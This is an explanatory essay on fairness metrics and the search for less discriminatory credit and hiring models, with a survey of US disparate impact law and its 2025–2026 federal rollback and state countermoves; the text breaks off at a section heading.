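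One type of model now seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 percentage points when the researchers measured it against the employers' real decisions. They then repaired the test records by changing the callbacks that age had most likely influenced, until the two groups had equal callback rates. Against the repaired records, the same model favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network did so by 9.5 points. Repairing the training data as well reduced the first model's gap to 1.7 points and made its predictions slightly less accurate.

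The contrast grew when they made the data more like a real applicant pool, where age correlates with other traits employers care about. In one version, 90% of younger applicants spoke Spanish, compared with 10% of older ones. The neural network then seemed to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original records, but favoured younger ones by 27 points on the repaired records. A firm that trusted its own records would have corrected the model in the wrong direction.

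The exact figures deserve some caution because the models were poor at predicting callbacks, ranking a successful applicant above an unsuccessful one less than 60% of the time. Sariola and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know which of the fictional applicants would have been good at the job, and that their method of repair could introduce new biases. They studied only age, in a single experiment. But the change of direction is troubling, and ordinary employers couldn't detect it because they have no matched applicants with which to repair their records.

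Defenders of error-based metrics can point out that Sariola and colleagues found the hidden discrimination by comparing false positive rates, after fixing the records. On this view, the answer to biased records is better records. Corbett-Davies and Goel call bias in recorded outcomes perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but they think a careful choice of outcome can reduce it. For instance, police in the United States arrest Black drug offenders more often than white ones, while arrests for violent crime match victims' reports fairly well. A tool that predicts arrests for violent crime should therefore pick up less bias than one that predicts drug arrests. Chouldechova is more cautious even about serious crime, because police solved only 46% of violent crimes in the FBI's 2015 figures. If police catch offenders from one group more often, every error rate based on arrests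 will be inaccurate.

Lenders are in a better position, because a missed payment is the event they want to predict. But their records can still be skewed. If the invented lender used to charge people in B more interest, the higher interest helped cause some of their defaults, and a model trained on those defaults will overestimate B's risk on equal terms. The lender can check for this by comparing borrowers who had the same terms.

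Employers usually have much worse records. Even if they use later job performance instead of old hiring decisions, the ratings often come from the managers who made those decisions. These employers should calculate selection rates as well as error rates. Narla (2026) calculates both in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, which compares a fairness adjustment across eight sets of results. If the error rates look equal but the selection rates are far apart, the employer should find out what counts as a good candidate in its records before trusting the model.

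## The case for the smallest disparity that still meets the business need

After choosing a metric, a firm must decide how large a gap to accept. One answer is that no gap is acceptable if a comparable model would produce a smaller one. On this view, a lender can defend an adverse impact ratio of 0.72 if nobody can find a comparable model with a higher ratio, but 0.89 is too low if a comparable model would reach 0.95. The limit depends on what the firm could achieve, so it tightens as methods improve. US disparate impact law contains a version of this idea in its third step, the less discriminatory alternative.

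### Many models, one level of accuracy

The argument rests on model multiplicity, computer scientists' term for the fact that most prediction tasks have many models of about equal accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, and so can select groups at different rates.

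The hypothetical lender's model gets 83% of its decisions right. Suppose the lender replaces one input, the length of an applicant's credit history, with a record of rent payments and retrains the model.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved, A and B | 720 and 480 | 700 and 500 |
| Defaulters approved, A and B | 60 and 80 | 50 and 90 |
| Approval rates, A and B | 78% and 56% | 75% and 59% |
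| Adverse impact ratio | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 83% |

Both models approve 1,200 repayers and 140 defaulters, so the lender makes the same profit with either. Switching from the current model would hurt some people in group A, where 20 fewer repayers would get a loan. But the lender has no business reason to prefer the current model.

Black and colleagues argue that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists, though the reduction may be modest. A firm that looks only at accuracy would find such a model only by luck. The disparity can be reduced more when a model makes many mistakes, because a very accurate model has few errors to redistribute.

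### The frontier of accuracy and disparity

Now suppose the lender has five candidates, including the alternative above, which appears here as W.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 83% | 22 points |
| V | 84% | 19 points |
| W | 83% | 16 points |
| X | 82.5% | 9 points |
| Y | 80% | 12 points |
| Z | 77% | 1 point |

The models can be plotted with accuracy on the vertical axis and the gap on the horizontal axis. A model is on the frontier if no other model is better on one measure without being worse on the other. The frontier runs from V, at the top right, down and to the left through W and X to Z. The current model is directly to the right of W, which is equally accurate but has a smaller gap, so the lender could narrow its gap without losing accuracy. Y is below the frontier because X is more accurate and has a smaller gap.

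The accuracy lost for each point of gap removed varies widely. Moving from W to X lowers accuracy by half a point and narrows the gap by seven points, while moving from X to Z lowers accuracy by 5.5 points and narrows the gap by eight. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy from its current 83% should choose W, with a gap of 16 points. If it accepts a loss of one point, it should choose X, with a gap of nine.

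### Ways to search

The simplest search drops one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the gap has narrowed. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people in and around US lending, and most described this as their main method. Several thought it no longer worked for complex models. If a lender drops the applicant's postcode, for example, other inputs may carry much of the same information. The method also tests only 20 models when there are 20 inputs, out of more than a million possible combinations of inputs.

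In a broader search, developers train many candidate models and pick the one with the smallest disparity among those that predict well enough. They can vary the inputs, the treatment of missing data, technical settings such as the depth of a decision tree, or just the random numbers that start the training. They already do much of this to improve accuracy, so Black and colleagues think comparing disparities at the same time would add little cost. Developers can also change what the model predicts. In research on US tax audits, models that predicted how much money an audit would recover had smaller disparities than models that predicted whether there was fraud, and the change required no new data.

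The most direct method adds disparity to the quantity that the software minimises during training:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A higher λ allows more prediction error to get a smaller gap, so a developer can trace the frontier by trying different values. A smaller gap doesn't always mean lower accuracy. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) found that some of its most accurate models came from methods designed to reduce disparities.

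However, this method uses protected characteristics during training, and many US lenders fear that a court would call this disparate treatment. An engineer interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* reached a compromise with the firm's lawyers to use such data only to compare models after training. Black and colleagues defend a similar distinction, because choosing between models does not make anyone's result depend on their race. They concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

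### Estimating the frontier from small models

A rejected applicant who sues can rarely run any of these searches, because the firm has the data and the engineers and may call the model a trade secret. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the applicant estimate the frontier instead of building a rival model. If the firm's model is far from the frontier, a better one should exist.

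Their method uses a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a large model will perform from the results of small ones. They measure performance by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and disparity by the gap in selection rates. In outline, the formula is:

lowest loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + h(gap)

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training records, and h is a curve whose shape depends on three more constants. The terms for size are added to h, so a larger model or dataset moves the whole frontier down without changing its shape, and developers can therefore learn that shape from small models.

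The applicant would train small models with different values of λ, plot their losses and gaps, and fit the formula to the lower edge of the points. Entering the sizes of the contested model and its training data into the formula then gives the frontier for models of that scale. The applicant would need test data, a small sample of the training data and the two sizes, but not the model itself. The formula has seven constants, so seven small models could be enough, though more would be better.

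Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records, using 100 values of λ with three training runs for each. One set of constants fitted the frontiers of models of different sizes well, though not perfectly. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they varied only the size of the model and not the amount of data, and they used only artificial data, which largely followed the pattern that the formula assumes.

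A defendant would also notice that several sets of constants fit the same points. Cen and colleagues call their method conservative because the formula gives an upper bound on the lowest loss. But they also suggest a claimant might choose a curve entirely below the observed points, which would make the firm's model look further from the frontier. They don't know whether a court would accept the estimate as proof, but think it could at least support a request to see the model.

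*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) instead presents a statistical test of the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Under its strict definition, an alternative must be at least as accurate as the current model for each group separately. The lender's model W would not qualify, because its accuracy in group A is 85%, compared with 86% for the current model.

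### Who has to search

Under Title VII, the complaining party must demonstrate a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues want firms to search for one first. They argue that a model is hardly "necessary" if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. As part of its business necessity defence, a firm would have to show that it had made a reasonable search. The complaining party could still propose a model that the firm had missed.

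There is some precedent for requiring employers to search for alternatives. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that employers had to show there was no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court said it was up to the complaining party to show an alternative, and Congress later wrote that rule into Title VII. Yet the 1978 Uniform Guidelines made a reasonable search for alternatives part of an employer's validation study, and in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006) an appeals court still placed part of the burden on the employer. If the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines, the argument for a duty to search will lose one of its better supports.

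In lending, the pressure to search came mainly from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises many lenders. A CFPB official called rigorous searches "a critical component of fair lending compliance management". *The Fair Lending Model* notes that the CFPB has since removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Courts have consistently found that the Act itself covers disparate impact, so a lender could still face a private lawsuit. But the lender has less reason to expect a federal examiner to ask about its search.

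### What "equally effective" means

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*, Justice O'Connor proposed that an alternative must be as effective as the challenged practice, taking cost into account. A majority of the Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Wards Cove*, and Congress then restored the law as it stood the day before that decision. Black and colleagues infer that an alternative does not have to perform identically and can cost somewhat more.

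Courts and agencies still disagree about how to word the test for an alternative. Some courts require it to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". The US housing department rejected "equally effective" in 2013 as too strict for housing cases. Federal guidance for lending examiners has used both "equally effective" and "approximately equally effective".

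Court and agency decisions about money also suggest some flexibility. The court in *Lorillard* said that avoiding extra administrative costs does not justify a discriminatory practice, though other courts have rejected very expensive alternatives. When the CFPB acted against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota for letting car dealers mark up customers' interest rates, it listed alternatives that would have reduced the companies' interest income.

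The first difficulty is deciding what a model must be effective at. Suppose an alternative model approved 30 more repayers and 30 more defaulters than the lender's current one. It would be just as accurate, but if the lender gains 200 on each repaid loan and loses 1,000 on each default, the lender would make 24,000 less. The lender could reasonably say that the alternative was not equally effective. But a firm can add requirements until no alternative qualifies, so Black and colleagues want courts to make firms justify their measure of performance.

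The second difficulty is that accuracy estimates are imprecise. An accuracy of 83% measured on 2,000 applicants has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The lender therefore has little basis for rejecting X, which measured half a point less accurate than the current model and has a gap 13 points smaller. If the lender rejected every model with a measured loss in accuracy, it could reject some because of noise rather than a business need.

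### Alternatives under consumer protection law

US consumer protection law offers another way to compare models. It prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP). A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

There is no separate step for considering alternatives, but Gillis and colleagues argue that weighing harm against benefit can serve a similar purpose. They compared the two approaches on public datasets about income, credit risk and mortgages, training between 250 and 464 models for each.

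| | Disparate impact | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the inquiry | A meaningful disparity | Substantial injury |
| Possible justification | Business necessity | Consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm |
| How Gillis and colleagues tested alternatives | Accuracy may fall only by a fixed amount, up to two points | Each point of accuracy lost must reduce the disparity by one, two or four points |

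On all three datasets, different models passed the disparate impact tests and the unfairness tests. In the income data, one model lost less than a point of accuracy and reduced the disparity by only 0.75 points. It passed the more lenient disparate impact tests but none of the unfairness tests. In the credit data, some models nearly eliminated the disparity but failed every disparate impact test because they lost 4.5 points of accuracy.

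The lender's model Z would lose six points of accuracy to reduce its gap by 21 points. It fails under disparate impact but passes an unfairness test that requires a two-point reduction in the gap for each point of accuracy lost, while model X passes both.

The unfairness approach fits a trade-off better, since a large reduction in disparity can justify a larger loss. But no regulator has said how much loss a given reduction justifies, and the law is unsettled. The Federal Trade Commission first used its unfairness power against discrimination in 2022, in a case against a car dealer group. The CFPB tried to do the same through its examination manual, but a federal court struck down that part of the manual in 2023, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. State consumer protection laws may now matter more, though several exempt most lenders.

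### When to stop searching

Critics in the financial industry object that a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be slightly better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule in which the firm keeps retraining until the expected reduction in disparity from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it.

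A firm can't know how much one more model can be expected to reduce the gap, but it can calculate a ceiling. The reduction can't exceed the smallest gap found so far, so the ceiling is that gap multiplied by an upper estimate of the chance that the next model will beat it. Suppose the lender's smallest gap is 16 points, a model costs 100 to train, and the lender values each point of reduction at 1,000. It should stop when the ceiling falls below 0.1 points, which means the upper estimate of the chance is below about 0.6%.

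Hays and colleagues tried this on census and mortgage data. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several tests fewer than ten models were enough. The gap often varied by about 20 points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. But the researchers used samples of only 3,000 records, and they expect models trained on a large lender's data to vary less.

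The rule deals well with endless retraining, but it applies to only one training procedure at a time, so a lender cannot use it to find out whether rent records would have helped. A firm that cares little about fairness will also stop retraining early, although an outsider could infer how much it values fairness from when it stopped.

The same objection can be made mathematically. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But they also prove that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close to the best model as it liked. If the law requires only significant improvements, the difficulty of finding the best model is a weak excuse for not looking for a better one.

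### Gains that vanish on new data

If the lender trains 100 models and picks the one with the smallest gap, part of that model's advantage is probably luck. Laufer and colleagues show how misleading past data can be with a deliberately absurd rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and produces no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it.

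Under Laufer and colleagues' definition of a less discriminatory algorithm, a court should ask whether the proposed model can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on future applicants as the existing one, with a significantly smaller disparity. Developers usually check this on data they have set aside, but by the time of a trial, one side or the other may already have used all the available data. Laufer and colleagues suggest that courts consider the proposed model's complexity, because a complicated model is more likely to have fitted quirks in the old data.

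Judging the firm in hindsight can also be unfair, because two models may look identical before launch and only data from later applicants shows which has the smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues would judge the firm's past conduct on the data it had before launch, but they think later data can help decide which model it should use from now on.

They also tested whether the gains held on fresh data. For two public datasets, they repeatedly picked the model with the smallest gap from 100 retrained versions, then measured it on data not used to choose it. On the larger dataset, on income, the gap shrank by 0.6 to 4.5 points, depending on the type of model. Performance improved for one type and fell for another. On the smaller dataset, on German credit, the gap did not shrink significantly, and the chosen model was the best of the 100 about 1% of the time, no better than a random pick.

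Even on the income data, the developer often rejected a model that later turned out to have a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should not punish a firm just because it considered and rejected such a model.

### Limits on what a search can achieve

Since even a perfect model selects groups at different rates when their base rates differ, a firm might argue that reducing its disparity would inevitably cost accuracy. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. They score a model as the share of qualified people it selects, minus λ times the share of unqualified people it selects, where λ now reflects the cost of wrongly selecting someone. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a model with no disparity can match any score up to:

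1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and p₁ and p₂ are the base rates. For the invented lender, with λ set at 1, the limit is 1 − (1,000/1,400) × 0.2, or 0.86. The lender's current model scores 0.62, which is below that limit, so differing base rates alone do not force the lender to choose between performance and equal approval rates.

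This shows that a better model is possible in principle, but not that anyone can build one, because the calculation assumes that the lender knows in advance who will repay. With real data, the best available model may still have a large gap, and under this approach the lender could keep it.

Any bias in the records also affects the search, because a model that corrects for it may look less accurate, leading the firm to reject it. Black and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that finding a less discriminatory model should not excuse using a fundamentally flawed one.

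Finally, which option has the smallest disparity may depend on the groups compared. X might have the narrowest gap by ethnic origin but a wider gap by sex than W. Practitioners interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said it was very hard to reduce disparities for every protected group at once. When the gaps conflict like this, a firm has to decide which ones matter most, because the frontier does not show this.

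## The case against any threshold on group outcomes

The officials who now run the US civil rights agencies reject the assumption behind the search for a less discriminatory model, that a smaller gap between groups is better. They believe the law guarantees each person equal treatment, regardless of how outcomes differ between groups. On this view, a firm should choose the model that best predicts repayment or job performance, apply it to everyone in the same way and set no limit on the disparity.

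On this view, the invented lender's ratio of 0.72 would need no defence, because it uses a cut-off of 620 for every applicant, unless it designed its model to keep out group B. Model W, the equally accurate alternative with a ratio of 0.79, might be the riskier choice. If the lender adopted W to change the ethnic mix of its borrowers, 20 fewer repayers in group A would get loans, and the reason would be their ethnic origin.

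### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

President Trump made this view federal policy on 23 April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. He argued that the law should treat people as individuals and that disparate-impact liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race to avoid being sued.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made this case in the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, partly on the grounds that almost every practice affects some group more than others. The law professor Gail Heriot has offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can name a job qualification that mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. She had not had to pay. If nearly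 every employer has a disparity somewhere, officials can choose whom to pursue, and the FTC thinks they have sometimes chosen for political reasons.

A disparity may also have causes outside the firm. Even perfect predictions would give a ratio of only 0.75 because the lender's two groups repay at different rates. To reach 0.8, the lender would have to reject some people in A who would repay or approve some in B who would default. The FTC argues that the only reliable protection from a lawsuit is to balance outcomes by race, which is close to what developers do when they retrain a model until its ratio reaches 0.8.

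The FTC's objection to the measurements is weaker. Lenders often don't know their applicants' race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses. The FTC points to the estimates' high error rates for minorities and objects to sorting people this way at all. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, by contrast, allows firms to process data on ethnic origin to detect bias. The FTC also calls the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test "suspect", but it offers only a court citation for each.

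The case against thresholds does not excuse deliberate discrimination. The FTC says that it will keep suing lenders that treat borrowers differently because of race, and that judges have long experience recognizing pretexts for discrimination.

### The opinion of 9 June 2026

EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department in February 2026 whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the agency interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, answered on 9 June that they were not.

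The Office's argument starts with the Constitution, which forbids the government to discriminate by race but does not guarantee equal results. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law is not unconstitutional just because it burdens one race more than another. The Office adds that the government may not push private employers to discriminate when it could not lawfully do so itself, and argues that disparate-impact liability does this. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

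The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used written and oral exams to decide promotions. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The adverse impact ratios were 0.54 and 0.34. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them because of race. The city could discard the results only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose a disparate impact case, and a low ratio was not enough.

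The Office stresses that New Haven acted on race even though the exams would probably not have made it liable. But *Ricci* also supports the other side, because the Court left disparate impact law in place and used the ban on disparate treatment to stop the city from overreacting. Since 2009, an employer that abandons a good test because of its ratio has risked a lawsuit from the people who passed. The Court did not decide whether the disparate impact provisions were constitutional. The Office relies heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Scalia, joined by no other justice, which doubted that they were.

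The Office reads Title VII as treating a disparity only as possible evidence of hidden intent to discriminate, rather than concluding that the provisions are void. Lawyers try to read a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional, and the Office modeled its reading on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court case on voting rights. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act to prohibit certain discriminatory results, but the Court held that the relevant section imposes liability only when the circumstances create a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination.

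*Griggs* is an obstacle to this reading, because the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose at Duke Power and the company still lost. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs and then introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair account of the facts, but the Supreme Court instead reasoned that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

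### Three limits on liability

The Office's reading changes each of the three steps in a disparate impact case.

The Office's reading makes the business necessity defence much easier. An employer need only show that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and the Office presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school diplomas are job-related. Duke Power required a diploma and two aptitude tests, so it would start with the presumption in its favour, and the employees would have to show that the requirements had no plausible connection with the work.

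The Office also requires strict proof of causation. A worker must identify a particular practice and show that it caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. This rule is sensible when a plaintiff points only to the make-up of a workforce, but it is harder to apply to a test or a model. An employer could argue that unequal schooling caused the gap in its test results. In *Griggs*, unequal schooling helped to explain why far fewer Black men than white men had a diploma, but the diploma requirement still kept Black workers out of the better jobs.

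Finally, the worker must prove that an alternative would reduce the disparity and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. If the invented lender were an employer and its five candidate models were hiring tests, it could reject X because X measured half a point less accurate, even though that difference is within the margin of error. It would find W harder to reject, because W has no drawbacks, and the Office accepts that refusing such an alternative suggests the employer wanted the disparity.

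The Office also argues that a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer may therefore be hiding discrimination if it refuses W, or committing it if it adopts W to help group B. It can avoid this dilemma by having another reason for the change, such as evidence that W's inputs are more relevant to the job. Black and colleagues, who defend choosing between finished models in this way, would dispute the premise.

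The opinion leaves several things standing:

- Disparate impact claims remain possible under Title VII, in their narrower form. The Office thinks white and male workers can bring them too.
- Statistics can still be evidence of intent. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted that they may support a claim that an employer had a pattern or practice of intentional discrimination.
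- Age discrimination is outside the opinion. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims by older workers in 2005, and the Office says these do not raise the same constitutional problems.

The opinion does not give firms a good reason to stop measuring, because statistics remain evidence. It is a stronger argument against an internal tolerance, which requires staff to change a model until the numbers improve, than against a review trigger. A reviewer who looks into a ratio of 0.72 may find a data error, an irrelevant input or a manager who overrode the scores. Correcting any of these is compatible with equal treatment, whereas an executive's order to reach 0.80 is harder to defend.

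### Federal action since April 2025

Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to review those already under way. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that represents employers, says in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the EEOC dropped its pending cases a month later and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar claims.

The president also withdrew earlier presidents' approval of parts of the Justice Department's rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The department rescinded the disparate impact provisions in those rules on 10 December 2025. Congress has never written disparate impact into Title VI, so the department's legal position was stronger there than under Title VII.

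For lenders, the main change was a rule the CFPB issued on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. It amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For decades the regulation had included an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. In its summary of *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB says it removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule also barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which some lenders had set up for groups with poor access to loans.

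In *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (12 June 2026), the Office of Legal Counsel agreed with the CFPB's reading of the Act. It argued that the Act's wording concerns a lender's state of mind rather than the effects of the lender's actions.

The FTC followed on 7 August (Husch Blackwell, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*). Its commissioners voted 2–0 to bring no more disparate impact claims under either the credit statute or the agency's power to stop unfair practices. The FTC also relaxed some obligations from past settlements with two car dealer groups and a person formerly associated with a third. One of the two groups was Passport, the defendant in the FTC's 2022 unfairness case. Because the FTC has now rejected the theory behind that case, a firm can no longer expect it to compare models under the unfairness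 test that Gillis and colleagues studied.

### The lawsuits over Regulation B

No court had ruled on the CFPB's rule by 5 December 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. SolasAI sells software that searches for less discriminatory models, so it has a business interest in the result. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027.

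*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The suit also challenges the new limits on special credit programmes and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for loans.

Much of the Washington case depends on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, covers effects as well as intent. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects found in statutes that do allow disparate impact claims, and that the original regulation relied on legislative history instead. According to *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), from Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs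 reply that the phrase is not limited to intentional discrimination and that the Supreme Court has treated such wording as covering effects. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may side with the CFPB.

### The case for keeping disparate impact

The best argument against the federal retreat is in employment law. Congress wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII in 1991, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, makes this point in *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion*, adding that *Callais* was about voting and that courts don't have to accept the executive branch's reading of a law. In March 2026 a federal court in California rejected another Office of Legal Counsel interpretation, on how the CFPB gets its funding.

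The group also disputes that the law amounts to a quota. A disparity alone has never been enough to win a case, because the employer can justify its practice. The group is thinking of practices such as unnecessary degree requirements, credit checks and limits on how far away an applicant may live. Removing a pointless credit check helps everyone who would have failed it, including white men with old student debts.

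Suppose an employer's software rejects everyone who lives more than ten miles from the office. The rule excludes 20% of applicants in one ethnic group and 50% in another, and the employer's own records show that people with long commutes are just as punctual and stay in the job just as long. A disparate treatment claim would fail, since the employer applied the rule equally and didn't intend to exclude either group. Under the Office's version of disparate impact, the employer could probably defend the rule by saying that a short commute plausibly helps punctuality. Under the traditional version, it would have to show that the rule served a real business need, and its records suggest it didn't.

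Supporters of equal treatment might answer that an employer that uses a bad rule harms itself and will eventually drop it. That may be true of a firm that checks whether its rules work. Duke Power never seriously checked, and a vendor's software can apply a bad rule at hundreds of employers at once.

Fourteen state attorneys general took the same position in September 2026 in the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, published by the Massachusetts Attorney General. They represent California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. They agree with the Justice Department that disparities can help uncover disguised intent, but they think the law should also remove unjustified barriers that nobody intended. They recommend that organisations collect data as one way to keep their practices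 fair. The guidance creates no new obligations, but firms can learn from it what these states' law enforcement officers intend to do.

The legal case for a threshold on group outcomes is strongest for hiring and weakest for ordinary consumer credit. Congress wrote disparate impact liability into Title VII in 1991. For housing, including mortgages, the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), though it warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not explicitly provide for such claims, and the Supreme Court has not ruled that it allows them.

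### What still binds a firm

The table shows where disparate impact claims stood in early December 2026.

| Decision | Legal basis for a claim | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, by race or sex | Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Private suits continue, but the EEOC avoids such cases |
| Hiring, by age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act and a 2005 Supreme Court ruling | Private suits continue, and the June opinion does not cover them |
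| Mortgages | Fair Housing Act and a 2015 Supreme Court ruling | Private suits continue |
| Other consumer loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and lower-court rulings | The CFPB denies that such claims exist, and two lawsuits challenge its rule |
| Hiring and lending in some states | State discrimination and consumer protection laws | States are adding protections |

Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises employers, warns clients in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that they can still be liable under Title VII because the June opinion does not have the force of law. The firm also expects defendants to try the Justice Department's arguments in court.

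*Mobley v. Workday* shows how much can depend on private suits. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software without success. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims to continue. The judge also held that Workday itself could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

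The court had not found that Workday's software discriminates, but Mobley's suit would have ended in 2024 if the law recognised only intentional discrimination. Rejected applicants seldom have evidence of what a software company intended, and they can hardly get it without suing first.

Some states are expanding disparate impact law as federal enforcement shrinks. Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* reports that Illinois added disparate impact to its Human Rights Act on 31 July 2026. From 1 January 2027, employers there may not use criteria that have a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent. New York and New Jersey made similar changes in late 2025. Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* explains that New Jersey's rules also cover housing and lending. Texas's AI law, by contrast, prohibits systems developed or deployed with intent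 to discriminate, and the National Law Review notes that a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent.

These state laws may face a federal challenge. Executive Order 14281 directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides them or whether they are unconstitutional. Until a court rules them invalid, a firm that operates nationally must comply with them.

Massachusetts has already used state law against a lender's model. In July 2025, less than three months after the executive order, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and to set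 up written policies and oversight for them. The state relied on its consumer protection law as well as the federal credit statute, so a similar case would not depend entirely on what happens to Regulation B.

An advocate of equal treatment could also object to Earnest's alleged method, because it judged applicants partly by how other people from the same college had repaid. If an applicant's own income and credit history predict repayment just as well, a lender can drop the college's default rate on business grounds, without aiming for any particular ratio. The two sides would disagree only if the default rate made the model more accurate. The lender could then keep it under the Justice Department's approach, but a state attorney general might ask whether the extra accuracy justified the disparity.

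## What narrowing a disparity costs the business

How often a firm has to choose between accuracy and a smaller disparity depends on what it costs to narrow the gap. If it costs almost nothing, a lender will struggle to defend an adverse impact ratio of 0.72 to a court, or even to its own board. If it costs a lot, someone must decide whether the burden falls on the firm's owners, the applicants who lose out, or the group that the model approves less often. Advocates of equal treatment would object to narrowing the gap even if it cost nothing. For everyone else the cost matters a great deal, and published measurements of it vary widely.

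### Accuracy lost in eight settings

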